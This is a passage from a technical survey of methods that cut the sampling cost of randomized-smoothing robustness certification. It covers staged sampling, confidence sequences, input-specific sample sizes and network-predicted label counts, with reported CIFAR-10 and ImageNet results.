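Savings in N multiply with those in K and b, and N is the largest of the three. In *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*, Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal (2023) list the heavy computation needed for inference among the main obstacles to using randomized smoothing. They found few attempts to reduce it, and most of the improvements they reviewed increase the computation needed for certification.

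A fixed N is wasteful because many images need far fewer copies. Voráček gives the example of an image that, after ten copies, clearly cannot be certified, so the other 99,990 are wasted. For other images, 100,000 copies may not be enough, but the first test has already used the whole error allowance α, so adding copies and testing again would break the guarantee.

#### Staged sampling

Horváth and colleagues reduce N when the user wants to know only whether an image is robust at one chosen radius. Their procedure runs in up to four stages, which use 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 noisy copies. Each stage uses new copies and has three possible outcomes.

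1. If the lower bound on p_A is high enough for the chosen radius, certify the image and stop.
2. If an upper bound on p_A shows that certification is very unlikely to succeed, give up and stop.
3. Otherwise, go on to the next stage.

Each stage may wrongly certify an image with probability at most α/4, so the total error stays within α. The stricter limit makes each test slightly weaker, so the last stage uses 120,000 copies instead of the usual 100,000.

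On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, this reduced the average number of copies for a single network by a factor of 34 at radius 0.25. The first 100 copies were enough to decide 85% of the images, and fewer than 2% reached the last stage. For an ensemble of ten networks, the reduction was a factor of 55.

At radius 0.75, the reduction for the single network was only about fivefold. That radius is larger than 1,000 copies can certify, so the first two stages can only reject images, and about half of all decisions came in the third.

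#### Confidence sequences

Voráček replaces the stages with a confidence sequence, a series of confidence intervals with a new one computed after each noisy copy. With probability at least 1 − α, all of the intervals contain the true p_A. The user can therefore check the interval after every copy and stop at any time without breaking the guarantee.

One way to build such a sequence is to update the interval only when the number of copies doubles and give the j-th update an error allowance of α/(j(j + 1)). These allowances add up to at most α however long the process runs.

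The other construction imagines a gambler who bets on whether each copy will get the candidate label. Each possible value of p_A has its own game, with payouts that would be fair if that value were the true one. A gambler in a fair game has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever multiplying their starting money by 1,000. If the money grows that much, that game's value can be ruled out at α = 0.001. The remaining values form the interval.

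Voráček compared the betting method with staged sampling on CIFAR-10. The table gives the average number of noisy copies needed to decide whether an image is robust at each radius.

| Radius | Staged sampling | Betting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,976 | 531 |
| 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,169 |
| 2.0 | 4,623 | 2,130 |

DensePure makes 400 denoiser calls per copy, so 531 copies would take about 212,000 calls instead of 40 million. The actual saving would depend on how DensePure's p_A varies between images, because images close to the threshold need many more copies than average.

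#### Input-specific sampling

Sometimes each image needs its own certified radius, rather than a yes-or-no answer at one radius. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that reduces N while still providing this. The user chooses how much radius to give up, for example 0.05.

1. Before certification, calculate for each value of p_A the smallest number of copies that keeps the expected loss of radius within the limit.
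2. Classify 1,000 noisy copies of the image and compute a confidence interval for its p_A.
3. Look up the numbers for both ends of the interval and use the larger one.
4. Classify the remaining copies and compute the certified radius.

Images with a high p_A get more copies, because their radius depends more on the sample size. On ImageNet at σ = 1.0, with a limit of 0.05, the average number of copies per image fell from 100,000 to about 26,000, and certifying 500 images took 250 minutes instead of 962. Giving every image 26,000 copies took equally long but produced a smaller average radius, 0.917 instead of 0.958, and reduced the radius of one image by 0.35. On CIFAR-10, the same limit reduced the average to about 22,000.

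The published algorithm uses the first 1,000 copies to choose both the candidate label and the sample size, then counts them again in the final result. The Clopper–Pearson bound assumes both were fixed beforehand, so the stated confidence is not exact. Drawing new copies for the entire final count would fix this but would require 1,000 more per image. Voráček also describes the method's control over the lost radius as heuristic, and notes that a confidence sequence can give a real guarantee if sampling continues until the interval is narrow enough.

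#### Predicting the counts

Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta (2024), in *Accelerated Smoothing*, replace most of the sampling with a prediction. They train a second network to estimate, from the original image alone, how often each label would appear among 100,000 noisy copies. They then draw 100 noisy copies to check that the predicted leading label is right. They report a speed-up of nearly 600 times on CIFAR-10, although collecting the label counts to train the second network took 180 to 190 hours.

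However, the network can overestimate a count, which makes the radius too large. The Clopper–Pearson formula cannot correct for this because it treats the predicted counts as real ones. The radius is therefore an estimate rather than a proven guarantee, but it could still help to decide which images are worth certifying properly.

Smaller or lower-precision networks also need less compute per call. Kumari and colleagues warn that compressing a network changes the model, so guarantees for the original may no longer hold. Certifying the compressed system itself solves this problem.
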